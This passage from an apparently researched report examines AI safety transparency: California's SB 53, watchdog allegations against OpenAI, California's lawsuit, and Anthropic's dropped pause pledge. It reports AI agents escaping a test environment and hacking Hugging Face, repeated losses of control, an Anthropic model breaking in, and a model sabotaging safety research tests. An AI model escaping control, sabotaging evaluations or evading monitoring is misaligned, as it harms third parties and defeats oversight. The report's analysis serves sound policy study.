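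Secrecy has risks for developers too. Goldman notes that Anthropic faced a wave of complaints earlier in 2026 after it quietly changed Claude Code, its programming tool, in ways that programmers said made it worse. Those users noticed the effect themselves, but they would have been much less likely to notice slightly worse answers to 0.03% of requests. A developer therefore gains most from staying silent about changes that outsiders are unlikely to detect.

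Critics can make openness less damaging to a developer by crediting the disclosure while criticizing the practice it reveals, as Greenblatt did over Anthropic's security standard. They can also spend more time on companies that publish very little, though there is less to write about a missing document than about a bad paragraph in a long one.

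## Can the law make developers keep their published promises?

Since 1 January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has required the largest AI developers to follow their own safety frameworks or risk a fine. This made some previously voluntary commitments legally binding, but developers still write the frameworks themselves, and only the state's attorney general can sue for the fine. The Midas Project has publicly accused OpenAI of breaking the law with one model in February 2026 and with three more releases between June and September. The attorney general sued OpenAI in November, in a case whose title page cites two laws older than SB 53.

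### What SB 53 requires

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the full text of SB 53. The act applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

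A large developer must write a safety framework, publish it prominently on its website and comply with it. The framework must cover catastrophic risk, which the act defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The developer must describe its approach to ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights and risks from models it uses internally. The act doesn't specify where to set thresholds or which safeguards are good enough.

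The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification.

Frontier developers must publish a transparency report for each new or "substantially modified" frontier model by the day they deploy it. Every report must include basic facts, such as the model's intended uses. Large frontier developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk under their frameworks, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer could apparently meet the last requirement by reporting that no outside evaluators were involved. A system card counts as the report if it contains all the required information.

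Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

The act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it. For large developers, the ban extends to statements about whether they follow their framework. Statements are exempt if they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

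A violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million, depending on its severity. The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that skips its shorter report breaks the act without risking this fine.

SB 53 deals with some of the problems that watchdog groups had already found better than others:

| What the developer does | What SB 53 provides |
|---|---|
| Deletes a promise from its framework without notice | It must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, if the change is material |
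| Loosens a rule shortly before releasing a model | This is legal, and the developer owes no advance notice |
| Releases a model without a safety report | A report is due by deployment if the model is new or substantially modified |
| Exceeds a limit it set for itself | It can be fined, if the limit is in the framework it uses to comply with the act |
| Alters a test result in an old system card | No specific rule; the ban on misleading statements might apply |

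SB 53's 30-day deadline runs from the date of the change, so a developer could rewrite a threshold, release a model under the new one and explain the change almost a month later. When Anthropic loosened its security standard eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, it published the new text and its reasons immediately, which is more than SB 53 would have required. Greenblatt's complaint that outsiders had too little time to object would be just as valid today.

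The act defines deployment more clearly than the developers' own policies do. A developer deploys a model when it releases it to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Letting companies use Claude Mythos Preview for several weeks before its announcement could well count as deployment. Whether Anthropic owed a report earlier would depend on whether those companies were mainly using the model or testing it. It would not matter that the general public lacked access, a point one of Anthropic's defenders relied on in the argument over its RSP.

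The definition helps less with Google's Deep Think. A developer describes in its own framework how it decides whether a model has been modified enough to need a new report, so Google has considerable influence over whether Deep Think needs one.

### What a watchdog group can do under the act

A watchdog group has no right to sue for SB 53's penalties or to demand documents. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The state's public records law exempts these summaries, along with reports of serious incidents and of employees' concerns. From 2027, the office and the attorney general must each send the legislature and governor an annual report that combines this information and leaves out names.

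Members of the public can report a "critical safety incident" to the office, which must review developers' reports but only "may" review those from the public. Most of the definition covers only incidents in which somebody was hurt or a catastrophic risk caused actual harm. The one exception is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test in July, and it is debatable whether that was a critical safety incident.

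SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It covers them when they report a catastrophic danger or a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. An employee who takes the same evidence to a journalist or a watchdog group would have to rely on some other protection.

The group gains a legal standard for the checking it already does. It can compare the framework with the transparency report and send any discrepancy to the attorney general, who takes tips through his website. In 2025 a developer's spokesperson could deny a breach without much legal risk. Now, if a large developer makes a materially false claim that it follows its framework, that claim is a second violation unless the good-faith exception applies.

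The state depends on outsiders doing this work. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) is an advocacy group that wants stronger AI regulation. Its paper *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the act has no systematic way to verify compliance, and that enforcement therefore depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It quotes Governor Gavin Newsom, who signed SB 53, as saying the bill "does a little, not enough".

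### GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project made its first allegation in February 2026, about six weeks after the act took effect. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, which it rated "High" in cybersecurity. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required special safeguards against misalignment for such a model. Misalignment here includes deceiving people, sabotaging safety research and hiding what the model can do. The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI released the model without these safeguards.

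OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It had explained in the system card that the extra safeguards are needed only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. It also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had included the system card passage to clarify it.

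Nathan Calvin of Encode answered that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous" to him. He thought OpenAI was trying to avoid admitting that it had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release. Mowshowitz and Adler also found the clause clear.

The Midas Project's second argument applies even if OpenAI's reading is right. OpenAI admits that it has no definitive test for long-range autonomy, and it relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts. The group said that OpenAI's previous, less capable model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. If that is true, it would be surprising for the new model to lack long-range autonomy altogether, though a benchmark of coding tasks might not measure the kind of autonomy OpenAI had in mind.

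Ambiguity is a weaker defence under SB 53 than it sounds, because the act's good-faith exception covers statements but not a developer's failure to comply with its framework. A court would have to decide what the clause meant when OpenAI released the model. If it already meant what OpenAI claims, the company did nothing wrong. If the system card materially changed its meaning, OpenAI had 30 days to publish a modified framework with a justification. Explaining the new reading in a document about one model looks like a poor substitute. Still, a court could treat the unclear wording as a reason for a low fine, since the amount depends on severity.

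OpenAI could perhaps have argued that the Preparedness Framework was a voluntary policy outside the act. But the act required a published framework from January, and OpenAI didn't publish its Frontier Governance Framework until May. Unless OpenAI had published another document to meet that requirement, this argument would have meant admitting that it lacked the framework the act required.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws and could not confirm or deny any investigation.

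### The missing risk tiers

The September allegation concerns the newer document. OpenAI states in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that this is the framework California requires. It covers four categories of risk:

| Category | Tiers in the framework | Nearest Preparedness Framework category |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offense | Three | Cybersecurity |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Three, mainly about biological and chemical threats | Biology and chemistry |
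| Harmful manipulation | None | None |
| Loss of control | Three, mostly described as "exploratory" | AI self-improvement, which covers only part of it |

Tier 3 is the most dangerous. For loss of control, it describes a model that outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects, works by itself for long periods, and can escape human control in ways that monitoring can't reliably detect.

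*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project alleges at least three violations in 2026. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of the three system cards gives a tier in any category or mentions the tiers at all. OpenAI instead reported on the models under its Preparedness Framework, where it rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity.

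OpenAI's framework promises less than Forlini claims. According to Forlini, it commits the company to assessing each new model in all four categories and assigning a tier from one to three in each. But OpenAI writes that it uses tiers to estimate risks "where appropriate and practicable", and it offers none for manipulation, which it thinks it can handle better by monitoring models after release. OpenAI also promises to publish "details of these assessments" in system cards or other reporting when a model launches, but no clause requires those details to include a tier. OpenAI therefore has a good answer if the accusation is only that it failed to publish some tiers.

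SB 53 itself supports a stronger accusation. A transparency report must summarise the risk assessments a developer carried out under its framework and their results. OpenAI writes in its framework that covered models undergo evaluations before deployment to indicate whether they have reached a new tier. If OpenAI ran these evaluations for loss of control, it owed the public a summary of what it found, and if it didn't run them, it may have failed to follow its framework. Under this argument, OpenAI need not express the result as a tier, as long as readers can learn what it was.

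The omission is more serious in some categories than in others. In biology, Tiers 2 and 3 closely match the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical levels, and even use the same comparison with the tools a novice had in 2021. The top cyber tier also resembles Critical. Anyone who knows a model's Preparedness ratings can therefore work out most of the missing information for biology and cyber. This isn't possible for loss of control because, according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework contains no assessment of that risk. That gap matters most because OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment in July.

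OpenAI told Fortune it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks, and described the Frontier Governance Framework as an explanation of how its practices align with regulations. OpenAI could therefore argue that a Preparedness evaluation counts as an assessment under both documents. That argument is plausible for cybersecurity and biology, where the definitions overlap heavily. For loss of control, OpenAI would need to identify tests it had run and show where it published the results. It may have such tests, since system cards often include results on deception and other misbehaviour under different headings. If so, it should be easy to tell readers which results belong to which legal category.

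OpenAI could settle the matter with a short table in each system card. For each of the four categories, the table would give the assigned tier, or explain why OpenAI considered a tier inappropriate or impracticable, and link to the tests. The framework allows exceptions, so an entry saying that OpenAI can't yet assign a tier would be consistent with it.

Both disputes show how much depends on how the developer words its promises. OpenAI makes some firm promises in the Frontier Governance Framework, such as publishing material updates in a changelog, with justifications, within 30 days. Other passages are hard to breach, because under them OpenAI "may" ask outside experts for input and tailors its safeguards "as appropriate". Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project told Forlini that companies are free to choose their rules and only have to follow them. In February he had called the apparent violation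 "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little.

### When a company has two frameworks

Anthropic separated its legal commitments from its voluntary ones before OpenAI did. It has a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53, and its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is voluntary. SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with "its own frontier AI framework", so Anthropic probably cannot be penalized under that requirement for breaking a promise that appears only in the RSP.

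Critics of this arrangement object that developers make stronger promises to the public than the ones the law enforces. For years Anthropic has asked people to judge it by the RSP, and customers, employees and legislators have mostly read that document. SB 53 seemed likely to make such policies binding, but a developer can meet its legal duties by writing a second framework and remain as free as before to drop the commitments in its original policy that made it look more careful than its rivals.

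Anthropic argues that a voluntary policy should be able to go beyond the law, or differ from it, as the company learns more. OpenAI makes a similar argument in its Frontier Governance Framework, where it reserves the Preparedness Framework for practices that exceed legal requirements. Lawyers would also have a reason to remove ambitious or experimental promises from a policy if each one could lead to a $1 million fine. A company with only one framework might then promise less overall. The legislature seems to have accepted similar reasoning for transparency reports, since the act encourages but doesn't require developers to disclose more than the minimum.

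This is a reasonable argument for having two documents, though it would be more convincing if the companies made it easy to see how the documents differ. Each company could publish a list of the commitments that appear only in its voluntary policy. A customer who relies on a promise to halt deployment could then check whether that promise is enforceable.

SB 53 also partly covers voluntary policies. Its ban on misleading statements applies to any claim a developer makes, in any document, about how it manages catastrophic risk. If Anthropic announced that a model had passed a test required by the RSP when it hadn't, the announcement could violate the law. A broken promise is harder to pursue this way because the company may have meant it at the time and changed its mind later, in which case it made no false statement.

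### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September 2026 and served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena at the end of that month. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes a broad inquiry into cybersecurity incidents at the company and doesn't mention SB 53. Cheng reports in *Rob Bonta* (2026) that Bonta also said his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

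He sued on 16 November. The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It also cites the state's public nuisance statute, which lets the state act against conduct that endangers a community or a considerable number of people.

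Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and told the public that it tested them under strict control and constant oversight. According to the complaint, OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had already escaped. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack only days later, from Hugging Face. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the attorney general it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. Most of these incidents may have been much less serious than the attack on Hugging Face.

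OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit appeared to single the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports that OpenAI had published since July and to its stronger safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

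The case shows how a state can act on published promises without a special AI law. To argue that OpenAI deceived the public, Bonta compares what the company said with what it did, much as a watchdog group would, but he can also demand internal records. He may not have received many. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) quotes the complaint, which says OpenAI responded to his subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Pusateri says the company has engaged constructively with the attorney general. If the complaint is accurate, even the attorney general at first had roughly the same evidence as the Midas Project.

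Bonta may have had several reasons to prefer the older laws. SB 53 lets him recover civil penalties, but in this case he is also asking the court to order changes to how OpenAI works and to make the company give up profits from the alleged misconduct. The attack happened during testing, while SB 53's reporting duties mostly concern deployed models or incidents that caused serious harm. The act also leaves other legal remedies intact, so he can sue under the older laws and could still raise SB 53, perhaps as part of the claim about unlawful business practices.

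By mid-November 2026, California's attorney general had apparently not announced any case brought specifically under SB 53, whether over the Midas Project's two allegations or anything else. That doesn't show the allegations were wrong, because his office doesn't comment on possible investigations and the second allegation was only two months old.

### The size of the fines

The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to it and 0.002% for a company with $50 billion in revenue.

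According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and added the good-faith exception. The act also does not define what counts as one violation. If a court treated each of the three OpenAI releases in the September allegation as one violation, the maximum would be $3 million. If it counted every missing category for every model, the total would be several times higher, but still small for OpenAI.

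The Unfair Competition Law's penalty is even smaller, at $2,500 per violation for each defendant. Bonta would have to prove 400 violations against one defendant to reach $1 million. The court orders and the repayment of profits therefore threaten OpenAI much more than either law's fines.

A small fine can still matter if it comes with an official finding that a company broke the law, since publicity about such findings improved safety at other employers in Johnson's OSHA study. A judgment that OpenAI had ignored its safety framework would also help customers negotiating a contract and other states considering a lawsuit. The effect would be weaker if OpenAI settled without admitting anything.

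### How other laws compare

California's SB 53 has become a model for other states. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes an emerging consensus around requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks. It lists SB 53 alongside New York's RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315, and bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days, and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. Illinois goes further on verification, with audits from 2028. An auditor could check whether a developer ran the tests it described, which neither a watchdog group nor a reader of a system card can do. California's SB 53 only requires developers to describe their use of outside evaluators, although the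 state passed separate legislation on AI auditors in 2026.

The European Union has the strongest enforcement powers. Its AI Act sets legal duties for the most capable general-purpose models, and developers can sign a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they meet them. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for a single violation.

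The European rules also cover more of what happens after a launch. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI promises to update its report on an EU-covered model if its reasons for considering the risk acceptable no longer hold, for example after further training or a serious incident. It also promises to consider every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need an update. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model is similarly safe or safer. But the public may see little of this. OpenAI calls this document a "publicly available summary" of the safety framework it keeps for Europe, so the regulator can examine material that outsiders can't.

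American consumer-protection law applies to all developers, regardless of revenue or computing power. Federal law bans deceptive business practices, and states have similar laws, including the one Bonta is using. Regulators have to show that a statement was likely to mislead people about something important to them. These laws work best when a company describes a safeguard that doesn't exist, and less well for forecasts or vague commitments to act responsibly. They are also less useful once a company announces that it is dropping a policy, because it is then no longer misleading people about that policy.

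The federal government may still override the state laws. According to CSIS, the government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI, and SB 53 does not apply where a conflicting federal law pre-empts it.

### Why let developers write their own rules?

California could have written the thresholds into law. The main argument against doing so is that AI changes so quickly that an early rule may entrench a bad policy, although waiting may leave the public exposed (Ziosi 2026, in *Trust but Verify*, a report led by Scott Singer for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace). SB 53 is meant to ease this problem by making companies disclose how they manage risk, which gives legislators better evidence for later rules.

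Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who served on the Carnegie report's advisory group, has also favoured transparency over detailed technical requirements. xAI's limit on lying illustrates the case for this approach. If a legislature had copied it into law in 2025, every model would have had to score below 50% on the MASK test. Some critics thought the test was irrelevant to catastrophe. Even if they were right, developers would have had to work on passing it until the legislature found time to amend the law. A developer that has to follow its own framework can replace a bad test within weeks, as long as it explains the change.

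Under this approach, a developer can also replace a good test that it expects to fail. Disclosure makes the change visible, but SB 53 doesn't require the new rule to be as strict as the old one. The benefit of flexibility therefore depends on whether somebody can check the developer's explanation and object effectively.

Ziosi and her co-writers call the approach "trust but verify" and say it empowers government bodies to verify what companies claim. ARI's view that SB 53 has no systematic verification is closer to the text of the act. The state receives summaries and incident reports, but the act doesn't provide for routine inspections or give officials the right to test a model. The Carnegie report itself concludes that California will have to build its capacity for evaluation and make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

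It also lists questions that the state has to answer to implement the act, such as how detailed a framework should be, but nobody has clear authority to settle that one. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the final bill removed the attorney general's power to make rules. Instead, the Department of Technology will recommend updates to the act's main definitions each year, starting by January 2027, and the legislature can ignore them. Until a court rules on a case, developers will keep deciding for themselves what counts as a "material" change or a "substantially modified" model.

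Three people who worked on the Carnegie report have since moved to organisations with a stake in its conclusions. Ball is now at OpenAI, and one of the writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, is at Anthropic. Another, Michael Chen, works at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the confidential reports. The report discloses all three moves and notes that they finished their work on it first. Most experts on this law are probably people whom the companies or the state would want to hire.

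The legislature could keep the flexible approach and still close the gap that the Astra dispute exposed. It could require a developer to report a result for every risk category in its own framework, or explain why it has none. Developers would still choose the categories, tests and thresholds, and a watchdog group could check compliance in an afternoon by comparing two public documents.

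## Why does voluntary transparency fall short without enforcement?

In theory, AI developers would disclose their safety results without pressure from laws or watchdog groups, but only under conditions that AI safety documents mostly fail to meet. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that sellers will disclose voluntarily if they know how good their product is and can prove it for free. Buyers take a seller's silence as bad news, so every seller except the worst does better by disclosing.

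### Three developers with something to prove

Suppose three developers sell models that deserve safety scores of 90, 50 and 10 out of 100. Each developer knows its own score. Customers know the three scores but not which developer has which, and they pay according to the score they expect.

If all three stay silent, customers expect a mark of 50 from each. The best developer publishes proof of its mark, which raises expectations of it to 90. Customers then know that the two silent developers have 50 and 10, and expect 30 from each. The middle developer now raises expectations of it from 30 to 50 by proving its mark. Everybody can then work out that the one silent developer has a mark of 10. Economists call this process unravelling.

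Voluntary disclosure works fairly well for capability scores, but less well for safety results. Customers choose models partly by their capability scores, outside bodies such as the ARC Prize Foundation verify some of these scores, and people would notice if a developer left a famous benchmark out of a launch post.

Publishing safety documentation takes staff time and can help rivals, attackers or opponents in a lawsuit. Suppose three developers deserve safety marks of 90, 50 and 10, and each publishes only if doing so would raise the mark customers give it by more than 25. If all three stay silent, customers assume each deserves the average, 50. The best developer therefore publishes, because it gains 40 marks. Customers then expect 30 from each of the other two. The middle developer would gain only 20 by publishing, so it stays silent, and the worst developer gets three times the mark it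 deserves.

Safety claims are also hard to check. If nobody can test a developer's claim to a safety score of 90, the worst developer will claim a 90 too. Customers learn nothing from these claims, so they go back to expecting 50 from everyone, and a developer that spent heavily to earn a real 90 gets no reward.

Outsiders often can't tell whether a silent developer is hiding a bad result or never ran the test. Suppose the possible results are 90, 50 and 10, all equally likely, and each developer is equally likely to have run the test or not. Developers with a 90 or 50 publish it. A silent developer is then equally likely to be an untested 90, an untested 50, an untested 10 or a tested 10, which average 40. Outsiders would therefore rate a developer hiding a 10 as a 40.

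A watchdog group can help with this last problem by asking whether the developer ran the test. Once a developer admits that it has a result, readers can again take its silence as a sign that the result is bad. Google, for example, published its Deep Think results only after telling the Midas Project that it had run more tests.

The most damaging problem may be that customers don't care enough about safety. A catastrophe would mostly hurt people who never bought the product, and a company choosing a coding model may pay as much for one with a safety score of 10 as for one with a score of 90. If so, no developer gains by proving its score, even if proof is free and perfect.

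### When does breaking a promise pay?

A developer that has promised to disclose something, or to run certain tests, still needs a reason to keep the promise. Roughly, a breach pays if

gain > (chance of detection × chance of sanction × fine) + (chance of detection × lost reputation)

The chance of sanction here means the chance that a regulator punishes a detected breach. Lost reputation means the business and staff the developer loses if the breach becomes known.

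In the table, a hypothetical developer would gain $20 million by releasing a model before finishing the tests it promised. All the figures are made up except the two fines, which are, in order, California's maximum for one violation and the European maximum for a company with $50 billion in revenue.

| Situation | Detection | Sanction | Fine | Lost reputation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
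| Nobody is watching closely | 30% | 10% | $1m | $10m | $3.03m |
| A watchdog group checks every release | 90% | 10% | $1m | $10m | $9.09m |
| It also sends the regulator good evidence | 90% | 50% | $1m | $10m | $9.45m |
| It also gets wide press coverage | 90% | 50% | $1m | $25m | $22.95m |
| No watchdog group, but a European fine | 30% | 10% | $1,500m | $10m | $48m |

The watchdog group can raise three of the four terms, all except the fine, which is zero for a purely voluntary promise. In the fourth row, the group makes the breach unprofitable, but $22.5 million of the $22.95 million expected cost is lost reputation. If this developer's customers and staff hardly cared, and it stood to lose only $1 million of business, the expected cost would be $1.35 million, even with the same careful checking and the same evidence for the regulator.

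No company publishes figures like these, and executives probably don't calculate them. But they do weigh a delayed launch against some embarrassment, and the table suggests why embarrassment influences some developers and not others.

The calculation also holds only if the promise stays in place. A developer that expects a promise to become burdensome can withdraw it before breaking it.

### Anthropic withdraws its pledge to pause

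Anthropic did this openly in February 2026, when it published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Until then it had publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. As part of this commitment, Anthropic said in version 2.2, from May 2025, that if a model in training became as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security, it would "pause training" until it had that security.

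Anthropic weakened the pledge with a footnote that allowed it to lower its own requirements if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, and so put the world at serious risk. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and press the US government to act. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the first version of the policy had a much narrower exception, for an "extreme emergency". They conclude that the pledge had always been conditional, but that Anthropic let people believe it was binding.

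Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It will keep its existing ASL-3 protections for chemical and biological weapons. Stronger measures, such as security that could stop a hostile state from stealing a model, are now recommendations for the industry. Anthropic still promises to delay development or deployment in two situations, both involving models that could greatly speed up research in sensitive fields:

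- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close to one.
- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk.

In both situations, Anthropic would delay until it could make a strong safety case of its own. In the second, it could also end the delay by matching its competitors' safeguards. A single competitor can cancel either promise, the first by moving fast and the second by being careless.

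In exchange, Anthropic promised to disclose more, adding regular Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic (2026) calls the goals "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and promises to grade its own progress. If it justifies going ahead partly because other companies' models are dangerous too, it must explain the comparison in a Risk Report. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

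Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave competition as the main reason. According to Engadget, he told Time that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone" and that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic argues in the policy that if careful developers pause alone, the least careful ones will set the pace. It admits that this had not yet happened.

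Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, was more worried about the pledge's effect inside the company. Declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced Anthropic to slow down while its rivals kept building. According to Gallagher, Karnofsky described "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the dangerous capabilities, though he didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions because of it. In the example of the three developers, the pledge created a very strong reason not to admit to a 10.

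The tests made that pressure worse because their results were rarely clear. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end. When the evidence is this unclear, a company under pressure can easily persuade itself of the convenient answer.

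The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle in which one company loosens its commitments to keep up, speeds up development, and gives the others a reason to loosen theirs. Chris Painter of METR liked the emphasis on risk reports but feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises in steps too small to set off an alarm. Williams and Freund think a pause would have warned governments more credibly than a Risk Report can. They add that if Anthropic believes the problem is collective, it should campaign harder for regulation.

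Engadget discussed the change alongside threats the Pentagon reportedly made against Anthropic the same day over military use of the company's models, but gave no evidence that the two were connected. Karnofsky says he had been pushing for the change for about a year.

Williams and Freund were dismayed at first but came to mildly favour the new policy. They reasoned that Anthropic could pause and fall behind, use its exception and argue that its contribution to the risk was small, or drop the pledge and explain why. They preferred the third option because they thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep a commitment it wouldn't follow. Their argument is persuasive, but if Anthropic wouldn't have followed the pledge, then one of the best-known promises in the field had restrained the company less than most readers believed.

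Anthropic published version 3.0 of its safety policy with its reasons and a changelog, and critics read them within hours, so watchdog groups had no hidden change to detect. In version 2.2, Anthropic had promised to update the public copy "before any changes take effect". Version 3.0 allows publication on the effective date, and Anthropic published it on that date. Even with months of notice, critics could only have objected, because nobody outside the company had the power to hold it to the old text. Anthropic has kept revising the policy since and reached version 3.4 on 8 July.

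Kaplan's reason for dropping the pledge is also a good argument for enforcement. If every serious competitor had to meet the same standard, Anthropic wouldn't fall behind by meeting it. Anthropic writes in version 3.0 that the best way to carry out its recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and judge their safety arguments. A law that only makes each company follow its own framework doesn't hold them all to the same standard, because a company can still lower its own when a rival does.

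### What a perfect document would still leave out

Even if a developer published every report on time, announced every edit and kept every promise, outsiders would still see only what it chose to write down.

In *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with others from OpenAI and Google. It assessed the documentation but didn't test the models. It found that outsiders can't reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, because these depend on Anthropic's internal software, private test methods, very large computing budgets or settings that customers can't use.

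Simula also found bad news under reassuring headlines. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, which Anthropic reported in the card, Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks, meaning that it actively worked against attempts to test it. The model and its safeguards had also become worse at blocking prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material that the model reads. A sevenfold rise could take a rate from 0.1% to 0.7% or from 5% to 35%, so readers can learn little about the danger from the ratio alone. Even so, most would surely want the summary to mention the increase.

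The researchers saw similar regressions in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 documentation and didn't think Anthropic was unusually bad. They credited Anthropic with disclosing more than OpenAI and Google about contamination, which happens when a model has seen test answers in training, but criticised it for no longer disclosing some of those details. A company can therefore disclose more than its rivals while becoming less open than it used to be.

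Some information hardly ever reaches a public document:

- **Raw results.** A system card may report that a model misbehaved in 2% of trials. The transcripts would show whether those were harmless misunderstandings or attempts to disable monitoring, and a reader has only the developer's description.
- **Internal use before release.** Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before the public heard about it. A model can do damage in that time if it escapes or sabotages the company's own research. Under version 3.0, Anthropic itself decides whether such a model needs a public discussion.
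- **Redacted passages.** Anthropic may cut material from a Risk Report for legal reasons, to protect trade secrets or privacy, or for public safety, and it doesn't limit itself to those grounds. It must get an outside review only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the cuts stop readers from judging the conclusions. People at Anthropic or its Trust decide whether both conditions hold, though many employees see the full report and can object.
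- **Tests that nobody ran.** A developer can describe twenty tests accurately and leave out that it cancelled the twenty-first.

Even an honest developer can't report what it doesn't know. By its own account, OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face attack from the victim, and Anthropic took months to notice the first break-in by its models. Better-written system cards would not have revealed either incident sooner.

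Developers have good reasons for some of this secrecy, since a transcript that explains how to make a pathogen shouldn't be online. The usual answer is to let a trusted outsider see the material and report on it.

### Independent audits

An auditor checks a company's conduct against a standard and can see records that the public can't. According to Gallagher, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) was beginning to build the means for such audits in early 2026. It is unclear whether AVERI has audited a developer since, or what access and publication rights it would get.

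Some developers already request audits. In both versions of its RSP, Anthropic promises to have an outside reviewer check roughly once a year whether it followed the policy's main procedures. Anthropic chooses the reviewer and presumably pays. The review doesn't cover whether the resulting decisions were safe, and neither version requires Anthropic to publish it.

Gallagher mainly worries that a company can pass an honest audit against a standard that requires little. She thinks Anthropic would probably pass an audit of its Frontier Compliance Framework because, in her view, the company designed the framework to be easy to follow. In finance, a separate nonprofit board overseen by a federal regulator writes the American accounting rules. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a similar system for AI, which nobody has built yet. The government would set the outcomes it wants and license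 competing private bodies to work out the technical methods.

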